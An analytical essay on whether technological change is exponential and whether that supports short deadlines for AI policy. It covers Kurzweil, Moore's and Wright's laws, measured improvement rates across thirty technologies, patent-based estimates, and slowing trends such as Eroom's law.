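# Exponential technological change and short deadlines for AI strategy

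## The claim and the argument it supports

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, like that of money at a fixed rate of interest. Many writers on technology hold that most fields of human activity change at a nearly exponential pace, and that people underestimate future change because they expect it to continue at its recent speed. In debates about artificial intelligence, this claim is used to argue that governments, companies and safety researchers should plan on having little time. The argument is that if AI is another exponential field, and a fast one, then AI able to do most intellectual work as well as skilled people ("advanced AI") could arrive soon.

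Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the idea to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The best-known modern version comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who has worked on AI since the 1960s.

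### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and claims that the rate of progress of an evolutionary process "increases exponentially over time". He gives two reasons. Engineers use the tools of one generation to build the next, so better tools bring the next generation sooner. And once a technology becomes cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, which adds a second layer of growth.

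Kurzweil expects every method to stop improving eventually, but he thinks a series of methods can keep overall progress exponential. For example, progress in shrinking the transistors on a flat chip starts slowly, speeds up and then runs into physical limits. Engineers then switch to another method. He counts five methods in computing since 1890: electromechanical tabulators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

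Kurzweil's most quoted estimate is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade. That alone would give about 14,800 years of progress in a century, but his figure is higher because he also assumes that the doubling speeds up. A "year of progress" is harder to define. He counts fundamental changes of method, so the result depends heavily on who draws up the list, and every chart of historical milestones has the same problem.

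For computing he has better data. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, had shrunk. It was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2001. A small model explains why this might happen. Let $V$ be computing power per dollar and $W$ the world's knowledge of how to build computers. $V$ is proportional to $W$, and $W$ rises at a rate proportional to $V$, so both grow exponentially. If spending on computation also grows exponentially, at rate $b$, then

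$$\frac{dW}{dt} = a\,e^{bt}\,W, \qquad W(t) = W_0 \exp\left[\frac{a}{b}\left(e^{bt}-1\right)\right]$$

This is a "double exponential", in which the percentage growth rate also rises exponentially. (Kurzweil's own solution has $t^2$ in the exponent, which would make the growth rate rise only linearly. The slip matters little, because the curve he fits to the 49 machines is a true double exponential.) The assumption that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge matters more. If each advance makes the next one harder to find, growth is slower, possibly much slower than exponential.

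Kurzweil writes that the law "applies to all of technology", though he adds that information technologies allow the most precise measurement. Much of his evidence comes from those technologies, including memory chips, communication speeds, internet hosts and DNA sequencing. This is a narrow base for a claim about technology in general, and an even narrower one for a claim about farming, schooling or law.

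### From the law to a deadline

People who otherwise have little in common infer from AI's fast growth that there is little time left to act. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that the "scaling laws", the regularities that link computing power to AI ability, need to hold for "only a year or two longer" to produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Congress can take several years to act, so he argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that the technology could reach that point while legislators deliberate. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues are critics of economic growth, but they make the same inference in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). They write that AI "is advancing exponentially" and that people tend to predict along straight lines, so policymakers may underestimate how fast and disruptive the change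 will be. *Why AI is accelerating, and why we have little time left* (2025) states the inference most bluntly, in its title, and warns that anyone who waits for a clearer signal will miss the chance to act.

Spelled out, the argument has six premises:

1. Most fields of human activity grow exponentially.
2. The pace of change is not falling, and may be rising.
3. Exponential trends last long enough for a forecaster to extrapolate them.
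4. AI is such a field, and its doubling time is short.
5. Advanced AI is only a few doublings away.
6. Planners should work to an early date for its arrival, not the middle one.

Kurzweil starts from premise 1, that technology in general accelerates. He infers that computing does too, and therefore that machine intelligence will arrive roughly on schedule. In the BBC Science Focus interview *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he keeps to 2029 for human-level AI, the date he first gave in 1999.

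Some recent work treats general technological acceleration as a consequence of AI. In his lecture *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects AI to speed up "science as a whole", though he grants that research productivity, the progress obtained per unit of research effort, has been falling in most countries for half a century. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise describes AI compressing decades of scientific development into years or months. Acceleration caused by AI can't serve as evidence that AI is coming. So premises 1 and 2 could both be false and the conclusion could still follow, as long as AI's own trend is fast and durable. If the general claim were true, though, exponentials in many other fields would have outlived the obstacles people foresaw, which would be some reason to expect the same of AI.

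Premise 5, that only a few doublings remain, turns a growth rate into a date. Kurzweil's favourite illustration, as he told Fortune, is the Human Genome Project. After seven of its planned fifteen years it had done 1% of the work and critics called it impossible, but 1% doubled every year for seven years passes 100%. The reasoning works because a genome has a definite length, so the fraction completed can be measured. AI has no agreed equivalent, so a forecaster has to choose a threshold, the level of some measured quantity at which advanced AI should appear, before counting the remaining doublings.

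Premise 6, on planning by an early date, is a separate commitment, and not everyone who feels the urgency accepts it. Amodei wants regulation designed for "the dangers that are emerging today", plus foundations for a faster response later, but that is not the same as planning for the earliest date on which the worst could happen. A planner who does accept premise 6 needs only much weaker versions of premises 3 to 5. If a one-in-ten chance of early arrival is enough to set the deadline, the planner doesn't have to show that early arrival is likely. In Fisher and Severini's terms, the argument is then a "weak" form of belief in transformation by AI, because it rests on probability, while the "strong" form holds that the outcome is inevitable. Kurzweil, who has called the coming merger of human and machine intelligence "our destiny", holds the strong form.

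### Three growth curves

Whether a trend can carry a forecast depends on which curve it follows. The exponential has the formula

$$x(t) = x_0\,e^{rt}$$

where $x_0$ is the starting value and $r$ the growth rate. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step upward multiplies the quantity by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000), it is a straight line.

The logistic curve levels off at a ceiling $K$:

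$$x(t) = \frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_m)}}$$

The logistic curve's percentage growth rate is $r(1-x/K)$, which starts near $r$ and falls towards zero as $x$ approaches the ceiling $K$. On an ordinary scale the curve is S-shaped. Absolute growth is fastest at the inflection point, which the curve reaches at time $t_m$, when $x$ is half the ceiling. On a logarithmic scale the curve starts as a straight line, then levels off.

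Hyperbolic growth has a percentage rate that itself rises, in such a way that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date $T$:

$$x(t) = \frac{C}{T-t}$$

The quantity doubles whenever the time remaining until $T$ halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. On a logarithmic scale the line curves upward and becomes vertical at $T$. *Appendix L*, a critical note on Kurzweil, gives an example in which doublings shrink this way, and after the fifteenth, about 27 years on, a doubling takes roughly eight hours. The note attributes this absurd result to exponential trends, but an ordinary exponential has a fixed doubling time, so its doublings never shrink. Kurzweil's double exponential also curves upward on a logarithmic scale, but strictly it never becomes vertical, and he is explicit that its growth rates "remain finite". The picture of history hitting a vertical wall describes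 hyperbolic growth, and a hyperbolic trend has to break before $T$ because no real quantity becomes infinite.

In their early stages, exponential and logistic curves are almost the same. A logistic quantity at 5% of its ceiling still grows at 95% of its original rate and is only 5% below its initial exponential curve. If it doubled every 12 months at first, it now doubles every 12.6 months, a difference that ordinary scatter in the data can easily hide. Yet the inflection point is only about four and a quarter of the original doubling times away. Even a rough estimate of the ceiling helps predict when growth will slow, because a ceiling ten times as high delays the inflection point by only 3.3 doubling times, or a little over three years for something that doubles every year.

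People who draw opposite conclusions from the same data often disagree about when growth will level off. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who believes he has fitted more logistic curves than anyone in history, argues that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil answers that they differ only over how long the levelling off will take. But Modis's approach can also fail. Fisher and Severini recount that in 2005 he fitted a logistic curve to internet adoption, while warning against taking it too seriously, and the curve levelled off at about 72% of the population. Use in the United States is now around 92% and still rising. Internet adoption was a fairly easy case because it can't exceed 100% of the population, whereas most technologies have no ceiling known in advance.

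### Doubling times and Moore's law

A quantity that grows by a fraction $g$ each year has a doubling time in years of

$$T_2 = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

and, going the other way, $g = 2^{1/T_2} - 1$. The word "exponential" covers a very wide range of speeds:

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | about 23 years | 78 years |
| 41% | 2 years | 6.6 years |
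| 65% | 1.4 years | 4.6 years |
| 228% | 7 months | 23 months |
| about 900% | 3.6 months | 1 year |

A field that improves by 3% a year satisfies premise 1 as well as one that improves tenfold a year, but it gives a planner no reason to hurry. Most of the urgency comes from the size of the growth rate, which the general claim does not specify.

The 41% row is Moore's law, the standard example of a technological exponential. Intel's *Press Kit* defines it as a doubling of the number of transistors on an integrated circuit every two years, at little extra cost. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Gordon Moore, then research director at the chip maker Fairchild, drew a line through five data points, component counts from 1959 to 1964, and projected a doubling every 12 months, to 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 he lowered the projected rate to a doubling every two years.

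The revised rate held up well. By the figures in the Computer History Museum's *2015*, an Intel chip of 1971 held 2,300 transistors and an Nvidia chip of 2015 held 8 billion. That is 21.7 doublings in 44 years, or one every 2.02 years. Moore was right in 1965 that growth would be exponential, but his original 12-month doubling time held for about a decade. Extending it from 65,000 components in 1975 gives about 70 million billion by 2015, roughly nine million times the Nvidia chip's count.

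Moore's law lasted partly because chip makers worked to it. Laws (2015), in *Moore’s Law@50*, calls it an observation that became a self-fulfilling prophecy and quotes Craig Barrett, a former Intel chief executive, who described it in 2002 as "a fundamental expectation that everybody at Intel buys into". That makes it an awkward model for fields where no industry coordinates around a target. Moore himself said in 2003, "No exponential change continues forever."

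### A quantity, its usefulness and daily life

"Exponential change" can mean growth in a measured quantity, growth in how useful that quantity is, or change in how people live, and it is easy to shift from one meaning to another. Moore counted components, but Mollick (2006) quotes a prominent business and technology journal that described his law as a doubling of "chip performance" every eighteen months, which is a faster rate of growth in a different measure. A quantity and its usefulness can also grow at different rates. If usefulness rises with the square root of the quantity, 41% growth in the quantity gives 19% growth in usefulness. If it rises with the logarithm, exponential growth in the quantity increases usefulness by the same amount each year.

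The same slide happens with AI. O'Neill and colleagues measure the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. The difficulty of the tasks that AI models complete with 80% success has doubled about every seven months, and they conclude that AI systems are becoming "over three times more capable each year". But a worker who can handle a three-hour job isn't obviously three times as capable as one who can handle a one-hour job. The difference in value might be smaller, or much larger if the three-hour jobs are the ones that employers pay for. O'Neill and colleagues do add that it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

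The further link, to how people live, is even looser. Kurzweil gives a good example, though he uses it to show how exponentials take people by surprise. The public did not notice when the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s, but everybody noticed a decade later when it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same length of time. The growth rate was identical, but the network was much larger and people had found more to do with it.

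In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), a reissue of his 2005 review of Kurzweil, the economist Quiggin describes an argument that starts from Moore's law and ends with an almost instantaneous change "in what it means to be human". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a much more modest claim in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They class even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, though they accept that both were transformative.

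The kind of change that matters for a deadline depends on the danger. Mass unemployment would require many employers to reorganise their work. A cyberattack requires only one capable system and someone willing to misuse it, and it can happen while daily life looks much as before. Amodei's main example of a risk that has already arrived is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that, he writes, "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape".

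## How fast measured technologies improve

The premise that most fields grow exponentially is easiest to test in engineering, because engineers have recorded speed, power and cost for more than a century. Researchers have gathered these records for dozens of technologies, most of which have improved roughly exponentially. But in the dataset with the widest range of performance measures, the fastest technology doubles in about a year and the slowest takes more than half a century.

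### Measuring an improvement rate

Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, choose a measure of what a technology does for its users, which should cover the things that affect a decision to buy. For solar panels, they use watts of capacity per dollar. They then collect values from as many years as possible and fit an exponential. The improvement rate $k$ is the slope of the line fitted to the natural logarithm of performance against time.

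The underlying data are fairly thin. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) contains 398 observations for 30 technologies, with 5 to 35 for each. Triulzi and Magee fit the trend line only to values that beat the previous best. Where a series is long enough, they also drop the points before 1976 to match the period of their patent data.

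The slope $k$ is a continuous rate, like continuously compounded interest. The doubling time is $\ln 2/k$, or about $0.693/k$, and the growth over a full year is $e^k-1$. The slope and the annual growth are nearly equal for slow technologies, since a slope of 0.03 means growth of 3.05% a year, but they differ widely for fast ones. A slope of 0.65 means growth of 92% a year and a doubling every 13 months, while growth of 65% a year would mean a doubling every 17 months. Papers in this field often write the slope as a percentage "per year", and a reader who takes that as annual growth will underestimate how fast the fastest technologies improve.

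### Thirty technologies compared

Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, fitted such lines for 28 technological domains. A domain is a set of devices that do the same job using the same body of knowledge, so fibre-optic and electrical communication count separately. The study covered 73 performance measures, and the slopes ranged from 3% to 65%, according to Basnet and Magee (2016) in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*. In every domain, the line accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the logarithm of performance.

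Triulzi and Magee added permanent magnets and hybrid corn, which brought the total to 30. This is a selection from their results, with the slopes converted into yearly growth and doubling times:

| Technology | Measure | Slope $k$ | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optical fibre communication | bandwidth × distance per dollar | 0.651 | 92% | 13 months |
| Wireless communication | data per second | 0.504 | 66% | 1.4 years |
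| MRI scanners | resolution per second per dollar | 0.475 | 61% | 1.5 years |
| Processors | transistors per chip | 0.363 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| Genome sequencing | base pairs per dollar | 0.293 | 34% | 2.4 years |
| Camera sensors | light sensitivity | 0.156 | 17% | 4.4 years |
| Passenger aircraft | passengers × speed | 0.122 | 13% | 5.7 years |
| Solar panels | watts per dollar | 0.095 | 10% | 7.3 years |
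| Batteries | energy per kilogram | 0.070 | 7% | 9.9 years |
| Combustion engines | power per kilogram | 0.057 | 6% | 12 years |
| Electric motors | power per kilogram | 0.031 | 3% | 22 years |
| Hybrid corn | bushels per acre | 0.012 | 1% | 58 years |

The median slope of the 30 technologies is about 0.15, or a doubling every 4.7 years. Thirteen have slopes of 0.24 or more, and the next fastest is at 0.156. All of these thirteen except 3D printing store, send, process or capture information, or share their manufacturing methods with the chip industry, as LEDs do. Engines, motors, batteries and wind turbines are all in the slower group.

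Cost data show much the same split. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) lists 53 technologies with statistically significant falls in cost. Only five had a slope steeper than 0.12, meaning that cost halved roughly every six years or faster: transistors, memory chips, hard drives, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Costs fell more slowly for the other 48, which include beer and polystyrene.

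Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) find in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* that beer and gas pipelines improve roughly exponentially, as information technology does, but more slowly. They quote Bill Gates's 2010 claim that exponential improvement "is rare" in order to disagree with it. Gates also said that computing had misled people about what to expect, and he was right about that, because anyone who expects a battery to improve like a processor will be disappointed.

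### Why the speeds differ

Basnet and Magee have a model that tries to explain both the common shape and the different speeds. In it, inventors make new ideas by combining pairs of old ones. On average each idea in the pool gets one chance to combine per time step, so a pool of $N$ ideas allows $N/2$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $P$, then

$$N(t+1) = N(t)\left(1+\frac{P}{2}\right)$$

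and the pool grows exponentially. With $P = 0.25$ the formula gives a rate of 0.118 per step, and a simulation that started from ten ideas came out at 0.116.

Every technology draws on this pool, but some make better use of it. If $K$ is the growth rate of the pool, the improvement rate of a particular technology is

$$k = \frac{A}{d}\,K$$

where $d$ describes how many other components a typical component affects, and $A$ is the power to which performance depends on a design variable such as size. When components affect each other a lot, an improvement to one often spoils another, so designers have to reject more of the available ideas. With $A$ held fixed, a technology with $d=2$ improves three times as fast as one with $d=6$.

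This fits the split in the data reasonably well. Chips handle signals, and engineers can divide them into modules that hardly disturb each other. A machine that carries power is harder to divide. Its parts have to be matched for power to pass efficiently, waste heat from one part affects the rest, and keeping the weight down often means using one part for several purposes.

The model's exponential shape comes almost directly from its assumption that the number of attempts grows in proportion to the pool of ideas. If a fixed number of inventors could make only a fixed number of attempts each year, the pool would grow linearly. Kurzweil's derivation of accelerating returns depends on similar feedback. The model's explanation of why chips improve faster than motors seems more useful, because it doesn't depend on how fast the pool grows.

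### Estimating every patented technology

The 30 measured technologies cover less than 15% of US patents, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*. In large fields such as software and clinical medicine, researchers have rarely measured performance over long periods. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) therefore estimates the missing rates from patents.

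Across 28 domains, Benson and Magee had already found a correlation of 0.76 between a domain's improvement rate and the average number of citations its patents received in their first three years. The number of patents in a field is a much weaker indicator of how fast it improves, according to MIT News's report on the later work.

The later predictor uses the position of patents in the citation network. Patents cite earlier patents, and these citations form long paths. A patent is central if many of the paths run through it. Since age and citation habits affect raw centrality, Triulzi and Magee compare each patent's score with its scores in 1,000 randomly rewired versions of the network, then rank it against patents from the same year. A domain's score is the average centrality of the patents that its patents cite. Electronic computation scores 0.78, compared with 0.27 for milling machines.

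A regression on the 30 measured domains turns the score into an improvement rate. To choose the predictor, the researchers repeatedly fitted the regression to a random half of the domains and checked its predictions for the other half.

Singh and colleagues sorted 97% of the US patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 domains and applied the regression to each. The estimated rates run from 1.9% to 228.8% a year, with a mean of 19.2%. The median is much lower, with more than 60% of domains below 12.5% and 82.7% below 25%. Only 201 domains, about 11%, improve faster than 36.5%, the rate the study uses for integrated circuits. These are continuous rates, because the regression was fitted to slopes, so the typical patented technology takes more than five and a half years to double in performance. The published version of the study gives slightly different extremes, 2% for mechanical hair removal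 and wrinkle treatment and 216% for a class of systems that exchange information over several channels.

Some of these rates are more reliable than others. Triulzi and Magee's estimated and measured rates differ by more than a factor of two in nine of the 30 domains, even though the final regression was fitted to those same domains. The largest absolute gap is for electronic computation, with an estimated rate of 102% and a measured rate of 33%. For genome sequencing, the estimate is 12% and the measured rate is 29%, while Farmer and Lafond's cost series, which covers 13 years, gives 84%, so a planner's forecast for that technology would depend heavily on which figure they used.

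The patent method's estimate of the overall distribution is more reliable than its estimates for individual domains. Twelve of the 30 domains have measured rates below 12.5%, and the patent method also puts twelve below that rate, ten of which are the same. Errors on individual domains seem to largely cancel out, so the finding that most patented technologies improve slowly is probably right.

The highest estimates are the least reliable, because no measured technology has a slope above 65% and any estimate above that extends the regression beyond its data. Magee told MIT News that the domains faster than integrated chips are mostly software and algorithms, which also have the fewest measurements. Software may well improve at those speeds. The patent study gives some reason to expect fast improvement, but it doesn't provide a reliable rate.

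### Wright's law

So far time has been doing all the work, as if technologies improved simply because the years pass. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed a different relationship. He found that the cost of building an aircraft of a given design fell as a power of the number already built:

$$C = C_0\,P^{-w}$$

where $C_0$ is the cost of the first aircraft, $P$ the cumulative output and $w$ a constant. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by $2^{-w}$, so cost falls by a fixed percentage per doubling. This is Wright's law, and its graph is called the experience curve. Workers get more skilled, factories get better tools and waste less material, and all of this comes from making things.

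The percentage varies widely between products. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates that $w$ is 0.38 for solar modules, which makes them 23% cheaper with each doubling. Transistors became 44% cheaper per doubling and wind turbines only 5%.

Nagy and colleagues tested Wright's law and five alternatives on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. One alternative was a generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of output. Another tied cost to annual output alone, as one would expect if all savings came from economies of scale. The researchers repeatedly chose a past date, fitted each law to the data up to then, and compared its forecasts with what followed. Wright's law produced the most accurate forecasts, but Moore's law came so close that the difference hardly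 matters.

The reason for the near tie is that output itself grew exponentially in almost every case. Suppose that cost falls at rate $m$ and cumulative output $P$ grows at rate $r$. Then

$$C = C_0\,e^{-mt}, \quad P = P_0\,e^{rt} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad C = C_0\left(\frac{P}{P_0}\right)^{-m/r}$$

This is Wright's law with $w = m/r$. The engineer Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and the data support it. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimated $m$ at 0.121 and $r$ at 0.318. The ratio is 0.38, which matches their direct estimate of $w$.

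When output grows at a steady rate, fitting the data can't show whether cost depends on cumulative output, as in Wright's law, or on time, as in Moore's law. The two laws predict different costs when the growth rate changes. If solar output had grown at half its historical rate, Wright's law would predict that costs halve every 11 or 12 years, while Moore's law would still predict every 5.7 years. Nagy and colleagues say that their database has too few such cases to settle the question.

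Milk shows how misleading the percentage per doubling can be on its own. By Lafond and colleagues' estimate it improves by 83% with each doubling of cumulative output, a far better figure than for transistors. But cumulative output of milk grows by only 0.7% a year, so a doubling takes about a century. (The estimate depends heavily on a correction for all the milk produced before the data begin.)

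Some of the other evidence suggests that time predicts performance better than effort does. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in the working paper that preceded their article, used patents as the measure of effort and found that performance rose exponentially with time even in domains where patenting had not grown exponentially. In the published version, the link between performance and cumulative patents was poor in nine of the 28 domains, while the link with time was good in all of them. Patents are a crude measure of effort, though, because a field can put much more money into a technology without patenting more.

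Wright's data don't settle the question either, because he studied the manufacture of fixed designs, while Moore studied a succession of new ones. The 2014 paper suggests that experience curves may suit a single design in one factory better than a whole technology. Lower costs might also raise output, rather than the reverse, because a cheaper product sells more.

If steady improvement reflects steady growth in output or investment, it will slow when that growth slows, and no technology's output can grow by 30% a year indefinitely. A straight line on a logarithmic chart doesn't show whether improvement depends on such growth, so a planner who extends the line can't rule out a slowdown.

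### Which technologies get measured

The most obvious objection to all these datasets is that researchers measure the technologies that improved. Farmer and Lafond, for example, began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because they could not show a statistically significant improvement. That was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but we can't conclude from the remaining 53 that technologies generally improve.

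The dropped group includes motor gasoline, crude oil, refined cane sugar and nuclear electricity. Nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times as expensive over the period the data cover. The price of coal, which the paper discusses separately, has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend. The measured cost of American corn, also excluded, fell by about 2% a year, but it varied so much from year to year that 34 years of data could not separate the trend from chance.

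Even the original 66 technologies were not a random sample. Farmer and Lafond collected what data were available. Lafond and colleagues used a heavily overlapping database, which they say comes from published experience curves, and a product that never found a market is unlikely to have one. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of data on both cost and output with no gaps, which excludes anything that failed early. Many of the chemical series come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they provide little evidence about the half century since.

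Researchers evidently measured the fast-improving technologies first, and the patent study gives a rough idea of how large the resulting bias is. Of the 30 technologies with performance measurements, 60% improve at less than 25% a year. Singh and colleagues estimate that 83% of all patented technologies improve that slowly.

The choice of years can also inflate a rate. The optical fibre series, the fastest of the 30, consists of 13 records between 1988 and 2002. An exponential accounts for 98% of the variation in the aircraft series, but that series stops in 1975. Triulzi and Magee also keep only record-breaking values, so no series can fall, and a long stretch without a record adds no points to the fit.

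An average annual rate of improvement can hide a long plateau, as it does for superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough. Triulzi and Magee have seven values from 1970 to 1995 for the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts, with a slope of 9.5% a year. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) covers the same kind of record from 1910 to 2020 and finds a 27-year plateau beginning in 1988. A plan made in 1995 that assumed continued improvement of 9.5% a year would have been wrong for two decades.

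Plateaus like this one are common in the 11 long series that AI Impacts examined. It counted 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21. The land speed record stalled in 1909, 1939 and 1970, and the fuel efficiency of farm tractors did not improve from 1940 until the series ended in 1970. AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye, without a statistical test, and several overlap with the Second World War, when research priorities changed. It also selected the series, partly from an earlier search for sudden jumps in progress. The series show that a long run of steady improvement is easier to find if one can choose the years, but not that half of all technologies are stagnant at any given time.

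### Which measures get chosen

A technology's measured rate of improvement depends as much on the choice of measure as on the years covered. When a measure multiplies several quantities together, their growth rates add up. The 3D printing measure multiplies printing speed by build volume and divides by layer thickness, machine size and cost. Its slope is 37.6% a year, but five quantities that each improved by only 7.5% a year would produce about the same number. Batteries are measured only by energy per kilogram, so they look slow by comparison, although part of the difference is real.

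Combining quantities is reasonable because buyers care about more than one thing. But no combination is uniquely correct, and a researcher who tries several measures for each technology will find some that rise faster than others. Nagy and colleagues avoid this problem by using only cost per unit, but that measure is misleading when the unit itself changes. Television sets improved a great deal while their price fell, so the price alone understates the progress. Nuclear plants became safer as well as more expensive, but spending on safety appears in the cost series only as decline. These errors make progress look slower than it was, so the datasets do not exaggerate in every respect.

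### A good fit and a slow rate

A good exponential fit is also weaker evidence of exponential growth than it may seem. A quantity that starts at 1 and rises by 1 each year until it reaches 20 isn't growing exponentially, since its percentage growth rate falls every year. Yet a straight line fitted to its logarithms accounts for 87% of their variation, well above the 70% mark that all 28 domains in the 2016 study passed. Most of the 30 technologies fit better than this example, with 23 at 88% or more. Magee and colleagues caution that even their best fits are not perfect exponentials, and Nagy and colleagues describe fits that range from very good to rather poor.

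With those allowances, the first premise describes the shape of technical progress fairly well. Roughly exponential improvement occurs in chemicals, crops, engines and electronics, and 53 of Farmer and Lafond's original 66 technologies became significantly cheaper. Such improvement is common enough that selection alone probably can't explain it, although many materials and fuels are exceptions.

Technologies improve at very different speeds. At the rates in the table, ten years of progress would make electric motors about 36% better and batteries twice as good. Processors would have 38 times as many transistors, and optical fibre would carry about 670 times as much data over the same distance for the same money.

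Advocates of short deadlines can fairly reply that AI is software and belongs with the fast-improving group. The patent estimates partly support this, but they are least reliable for that group and stop in 2015, before the recent fall in the cost of using AI.

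## Where growth is steady, slowing or reversed

"Most fields of human activity" covers much more than devices and materials. If the claim is right, incomes, harvests, health, travel and science should grow exponentially too. Statisticians have tracked all of these for decades, and the evidence is mixed. Rates in the table are per year unless otherwise stated, and "linear" means growth by a constant amount.

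| Field | Measure | Rate and period | Shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | US output per person | 2.2% (1950–2005), 1.3% (2005–2024) | exponential, slowing |
| Efficiency | US total factor productivity | about 2% (1948–1973), under 1% (since 2005) | exponential, slowing |
| Science | papers published worldwide | about 4% (modern era to 2018) | exponential |
| Farming | US yields of four major crops | 1.3% on average (1960–2015) | close to linear |
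| Health | women's life expectancy in the leading country | almost 2.5 years per decade (1840–2000), less since | linear, slowing |
| Health | US life expectancy | 78.9 years in 2014, 79.0 in 2024 | flat |
| Travel | cruising speed of airliners | about 900 km/h (since around 1960) | flat |
| Genetics | cost of sequencing a human genome | −44% (2001–2022) | exponential fall, very uneven |
| Medicine | new drugs per research dollar | −7% (1950–2010), little net change (2010–2024) | exponential fall, then flat |

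### Income, food, health and travel

Output per person comes closest to the textbook exponential. In the United States it doubled about every 32 years between 1950 and 2005. At the rate since then a doubling takes 53 years, and Britain's output per person has grown by only about half a percent a year since 2007. Total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, has slowed as well. Some industries have gone backwards. From official data, ITIF (2026), a technology policy institute in Washington, reports that labour productivity in American manufacturing fell by 0.3% a year between 2014 and 2024, and in pharmaceuticals by 2.4% a year. (Across American business as a whole, growth in output per hour did pick up to more than 2% in 2024, but a single year is weak evidence of a trend.)

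Farm yields have risen a great deal, but not exponentially for long. *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) reports that American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. For hybrid corn, *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) estimates an improvement rate of 1.2% to 2.4% a year over three decades. That estimate assumes exponential growth, but at 1.5% a year for 30 years, an exponential and a straight line never differ by more than about 3%, less than the effect of one bad summer. The longer record fits a straight line better. American corn has gained roughly two bushels an acre each year since the 1950s, which was about 4% a year when an acre yielded 50 bushels and is about 1% now that it yields around 180.

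Life expectancy also rises linearly where it rises. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy*, found that women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest rose by almost three months a year for 160 years. Olshansky and colleagues (2024) find that gains in the longest-lived countries have slowed since 1990. However, an adult's risk of dying doubles with roughly every eight years of age, so halving the death rate at every age adds about eight years of life. Exponentially falling death rates therefore produce a linear rise in life expectancy, and someone who wanted to show exponential progress could legitimately plot death rates instead.

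A new Boeing 787 cruises about as fast as the Boeing 707 did in 1958. Concorde flew at more than twice that speed from 1976 to 2003, and nothing has replaced it. The engineering data show faster progress for aircraft only because they include passenger numbers as well as speed, and end in 1975.

The cost of sequencing a genome is the only entry in the table that behaves like a computing technology. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put it at about $95 million in 2001 and a little over $500 in 2022, a halving every 14 months on average. But the pace varied widely. Between 2007 and 2015, as machines that read millions of DNA fragments in parallel took over, the cost halved about every eight months, from about $7 million to about $1,200. From 2015 to 2022 it halved about every five years. A forecaster extending the 2007–2015 trend would have predicted a cost of about a dollar in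 2022.

### Eroom's law

Drug research became much less productive per dollar over the same decades, even though its tools got much cheaper. In 2012 the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and his co-authors named this pattern "Eroom's law", which is "Moore" spelled backwards. They wrote, in a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*, that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved roughly every nine years since 1950. That amounts to a hundredfold fall by 2010 after adjusting for inflation, a figure Scannell gives in a later essay, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. The number of approvals stayed between about 20 and 30 a year until around 2010, while spending per drug kept rising.

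Eroom's law counts against the expectation that exponential progress in one part of a field will spread to the rest. Between 1950 and 2010, DNA sequencing, X-ray crystallography and the automated screening of compounds all came into wide use or became orders of magnitude cheaper. Scannell offers two linked reasons why these advances didn't help drug development more. The first is that a drug works as well as before when its patent expires but often falls to around 10% of the branded price, so a new drug for the same illness has to beat one that is both good and cheap. Generic drugs made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%. Companies therefore move to illnesses where research has had less success.

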